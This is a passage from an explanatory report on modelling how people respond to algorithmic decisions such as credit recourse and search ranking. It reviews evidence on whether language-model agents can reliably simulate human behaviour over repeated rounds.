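| Who acts | A fixed share, or more people near the threshold | A fifth of emailed borrowers looked at the page in the first year; the strongest response was at scores of 600 to 638 |
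| How far they get | Exactly to the target, or a random distance | 8.2 points on average among people who looked because of an email |
| Whether they improve | Always, never, or according to a causal model | Fewer late payments on existing accounts; repayment of a new loan unknown |

The biggest gaps concern reapplication and repayment of the next loan. They are hard to fill because, as Bell and colleagues noted, there is no public dataset on recourse.

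The evidence also suggests that assuming people land exactly on the threshold overstates how much they improve. Most of the emailed borrowers never looked at their score, and the average gain among those who did was small. People receive recourse advice when they want a loan, so they may well pay more attention to it than to a quarterly email. But that is a guess, and a modeller who assumes that half or more of people act needs evidence for that share.

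### Measuring how far a platform steers its users

Researchers have measured people's responses more directly on search engines, without the search company's help. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) wrote a browser extension that rearranges search results before the user sees them. For each search, it picked an arrangement at random, such as swapping the first two results, and recorded which position the user clicked. The extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it made the change, too briefly for people to notice. Over five months, 85 participants supplied 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

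The top result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down one place, a loss of 44 percent of its clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, or about 63 percent. On pages with advertisements and shopping boxes, those elements and a drop of one place together reduced its clicks by 66 percent, though only 3.2 percent of the recorded events involved a shopping box.

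The team wanted to measure what researchers call performative power, a platform's ability to change what its users do. In words, the definition is

performative power = the largest average change in users' outcomes that the platform could cause by acting differently

Google's performative power is at least 0.27 if the outcome is whether a user clicks on the usual top result, because moving that result down two places changes its click rate by that much. It could be higher, since the team tried only a few mild rearrangements.

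These figures can be used to check a rule from an earlier simulation. Chaney and colleagues multiplied an item's value by rank^(−0.8), which lowers its weight by 43 percent in second place and 58 percent in third. The measured losses of clicks on Google were 44 and 63 percent. These are close, but the simulated users always choose the item with the highest weighted value, so the effect of position on their choices can be larger or smaller than in the click data, depending on how much the items differ in value.

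Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that every ranking they tried was therefore close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked pages by their clicks would tend to confirm the order it already used, much as the patrols in the urn model confirm the allocation that produced them. Still, Google's usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were there, which is evidence that Google's order reflected relevance.

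The size of the effect depends on the setting. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advertisement in the top slot received about 21 percent more clicks than one in the second. The team had also contacted the 85 participants personally. However, the European Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks in the UK for a drop of two places.

The experiment measures the immediate response to one page of results. Its design assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect the user's later searches, so it cannot show how people adapt over months. A similar extension can also measure effects on attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes one that reordered posts on the social network X to increase or decrease how much partisan hostility people saw, and inserted survey questions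 into their feeds.

### Replacing the rule with a language model

A written behaviour rule represents a rejected applicant as a few numbers. A simulation can instead give a language model a description of the person and her situation in words, and use the model's output as her response. Simulations of this kind, called generative agent-based models, have spread quickly since 2023.

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes the usual parts of a language-model agent. The persona is a written description that may come from the researcher, another language model or survey data. A memory module stores past events and retrieves the relevant ones, and a planning module prompts the language model for a plan before prompting it for an action. In each round, the program combines the persona, the memories and the current situation into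 a prompt. The language model returns an action, and the program computes its consequences and adds them to the agent's memory.

To simulate recourse, a researcher might give the agent the persona of a 34-year-old nurse with two credit cards. The researcher would tell the agent that the bank had rejected the nurse's application and wanted a score 30 points higher, then ask whether the nurse would try to raise the score, apply elsewhere or give up.

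*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates academic research over many rounds of rejection. Each simulated researcher has areas of expertise, a reputation, a budget and a memory of past reviews. Conferences accept a fixed share of submissions, which is a version of the top-k rule. After a rejection, a language model receives the reviews, the paper's history, the researcher's remaining budget and the cost of another attempt, and chooses whether to abandon, revise or resubmit the paper. Researchers leave when they run out of money.

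Across 61 runs with more than 40,000 simulated researchers, resubmission raised the workload per active reviewer from about two reviews to 6.64. In another test, Jin and colleagues doubled the number of papers each project could submit. More papers were accepted, but when the supply of grants was fixed, the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39 to 24 percent.

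The workload depends heavily on how often the agents give up. Fonseca and colleagues stated their assumption that nobody gives up, so readers could question it. In a generative simulation, the equivalent assumption comes from the language model and the wording of the prompt, and researchers can find it only by running the agents and counting how many give up. Modellers still write many rules by hand, including the budgets and the acceptance rate in this case. Dave and colleagues describe choosing what to leave to the language model and what to fix in rules as a central design question.

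### What counts as validation

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to imitate human behaviour. They require a validation to test the mechanism or outcome the simulation is meant to explain, and to use data from people or an experiment registered in advance. They also require the result to hold over repeated runs and, where feasible, under changes to key settings.

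Many of the studies fell short. They often relied on the agents seeming believable, or on an aggregate measure that looked right but had little connection to the mechanism in question. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), notes that the researchers themselves or other language models sometimes judged believability. An agent can write a convincing complaint about a loan rejection and still reapply far more often than a real person would.

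A match with a known social pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. Language models are trained on the scientific literature, so an apparent discovery may only repeat a published finding, a problem Larooij and Törnberg call data leakage. Even when agents reproduce the direction of an effect, they can get its size wrong. In a simulation of the discussion website Reddit, agents, like people, followed an early like or dislike on a comment, but they did so more strongly than people do.

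Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may worsen the long-standing problem of validation, because it is hard to explain why a model gave a particular answer and the same prompt can produce different ones. Their literature search ended in March 2025, and one person classified the studies. Newer language models may imitate people better, but they would still need the same kinds of tests.

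### Evidence that simulated answers match real ones

The strongest evidence that language models can stand in for people comes from survey experiments. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) draws on 70 experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer as a range of Americans would under each experimental condition. They used the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions to predict the real effect.

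The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of human forecasters. In an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, the correlation was 0.85. It remained high for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so data leakage cannot explain the result. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those for pooled expert forecasts.

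This is good evidence that a language model can help a researcher choose which of several messages to test. The model is less useful for setting the parameters of a simulation, because its predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A high correlation does not rule out this error. If three letters to borrowers raise the share who act by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and the predicted increases are 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is twice the true effect.

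In the survey experiments, people also read something once and then answered questions. They did not compete for places, see the results of their choices or come back a year later.

### Predicting an effect and reproducing it

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 classic social science experiments to test what happens when agents interact. The experiments cover subjects such as cooperation, markets and the spread of information. Each compares two or more conditions that differ in a single factor, such as whether participants can punish one another.

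The researchers tested eight language models in two ways. First, they described the experiment to the model and asked which way the effect would go. Second, they had agents based on the same model take part in the experiment, each acting only on what it could see, and measured the effect from the agents' actions. The score is the share of results in the same direction as the human study minus the share in the opposite direction, so random guessing would give about zero.

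The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when asked to predict the direction of each effect and 0.453 when its agents had to reproduce it. On average, it predicted 27.6 of the 30 effects correctly, but its agents reproduced only 19.8. They produced no effect in 4 cases and the opposite effect in 6.2. All eight models scored lower in the simulations than when predicting, and the lowest simulation score was 0.140.

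Part of the gap may come from memory, since a model trained on descriptions of a classic experiment can recall its result when asked. But the agents did not do significantly better when Zheng and colleagues gave them the model's own prediction. Larger groups of agents did not help either. Rewording the role-play instructions mattered much more, moving GLM-5.3's score from 0.453 to as low as 0.220 and as high as 0.593.

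The score also varied with the type of experiment. Averaged over the eight models, it was 0.533 for markets, reputation and labour but only 0.011 for networks and communication. Zheng and colleagues also rated each experiment from 1 to 4 by the number of steps between the change in conditions and the outcome. At level 1, a single action settles the outcome, while at level 3 it builds up over several rounds of group interaction. Agents reproduced the human result less often in experiments with more steps. Recourse followed by retraining would be level 3 or 4 on this scale.

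The benchmark compares each experiment with a single human study, and some of those studies might not replicate. The ratings of the number of steps also involve judgment. The pattern is consistent with errors building up from step to step, but the researchers could not observe those errors directly. The test was lenient about effect size, because it counted any effect in the right direction as a success.

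### Averages, variation and new policies

A simulated population can match a real one in its average behaviour and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a policy. Suppose a lender asks 100 rejected applicants to raise their credit scores by 30 points. Fifty of them gain 40 points and the rest gain nothing, while all 100 simulated applicants gain 20. The average gain is 20 points in both groups, but half of the real applicants reach the target and none of the simulated ones do. If the target were 15 points, all of the simulated applicants would reach it, and some would miss out if there were too few loans for all of them.

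Language models are prone to this error. Dave and colleagues cite research in which agents converge on an "average persona", and Zheng and colleagues describe studies in which simulated answers came close to the human average but varied too little. In their own experiments, swapping one set of personas for another made no detectable difference to the results. The personas may have been too similar, or the language models may have barely used them.

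Zheng and colleagues prove with a small example that matching the variation as well is still not enough. Two people each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first person always repeats her choice. If the second cannot see what she chose, he repeats his own, and the two agree half of the time. If he can see it, a human in his position copies her, so they always agree, while a language-model agent does the opposite, so they never agree. In every round and every condition, each participant is equally likely to choose 0 or 1. A researcher who checked only how often each option was chosen would therefore find a perfect match, even though seeing her choice makes humans agree with her more often and language-model agents less often.

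Agents might likewise reapply at the observed rate under a bank's current rejection letters but react to a new kind of advice differently from real applicants, which is the Lucas critique again. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which choosing models for their accuracy on individual answers did not reliably improve the models' estimates of effects.

A simulation that compares policies therefore needs above all to match how people respond to a change of policy. If it has a threshold, it also needs to match the variation between people, especially near the threshold. A long-run simulation also needs data on how the same person behaves after a second or third rejection, which a one-time survey cannot supply.

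### How errors grow over rounds

Small errors in behaviour can become large ones when a simulation repeats them. Suppose that 60 percent of people try again after each rejection, but 80 percent of the simulated agents do. After one rejection, the simulation has a third too many applicants still trying. After five, it has about four times as many as there should be, because 33 percent of the agents are still trying, compared with 8 percent of people.

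If simulated agents react more strongly than real people, the simulation can also be wrong about whether retraining settles down. In the theory of Perdomo and colleagues, each retraining leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the distance to the stable model, where ε measures how strongly people react. If exactly that fraction remains and it is 0.6 for real borrowers, it would be 1.2 for agents that react twice as strongly. A decision threshold that starts 10 points from its stable value would then be less than 1 point away after five rounds of retraining with real borrowers but about 25 points away with the agents, so the simulation would wrongly predict instability.

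Not every error grows. When retraining converges, it gradually erases the effect of a mistake in the simulated starting population, although a wrong assumption about how people react can still make it settle on the wrong value. A fixed number of places also limits the damage, because the number of people accepted stays the same however many reapply, but the number who follow the advice without gaining a place still varies.

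Researchers could use the Sallie Mae experiment to test language-model agents over several rounds. They would give the agents the emails, simulate two years of payments and compare the results with the real ones. The agents would have to reproduce three findings: the average effect was small, it was concentrated among people with scores between 600 and 638, and the fall in late payments faded while the gain in scores lasted. But the results have been public since 2019, so they may be in a language model's training data. A cleaner test would use a lender's unpublished trial and have the researchers record their prediction before seeing the outcome.
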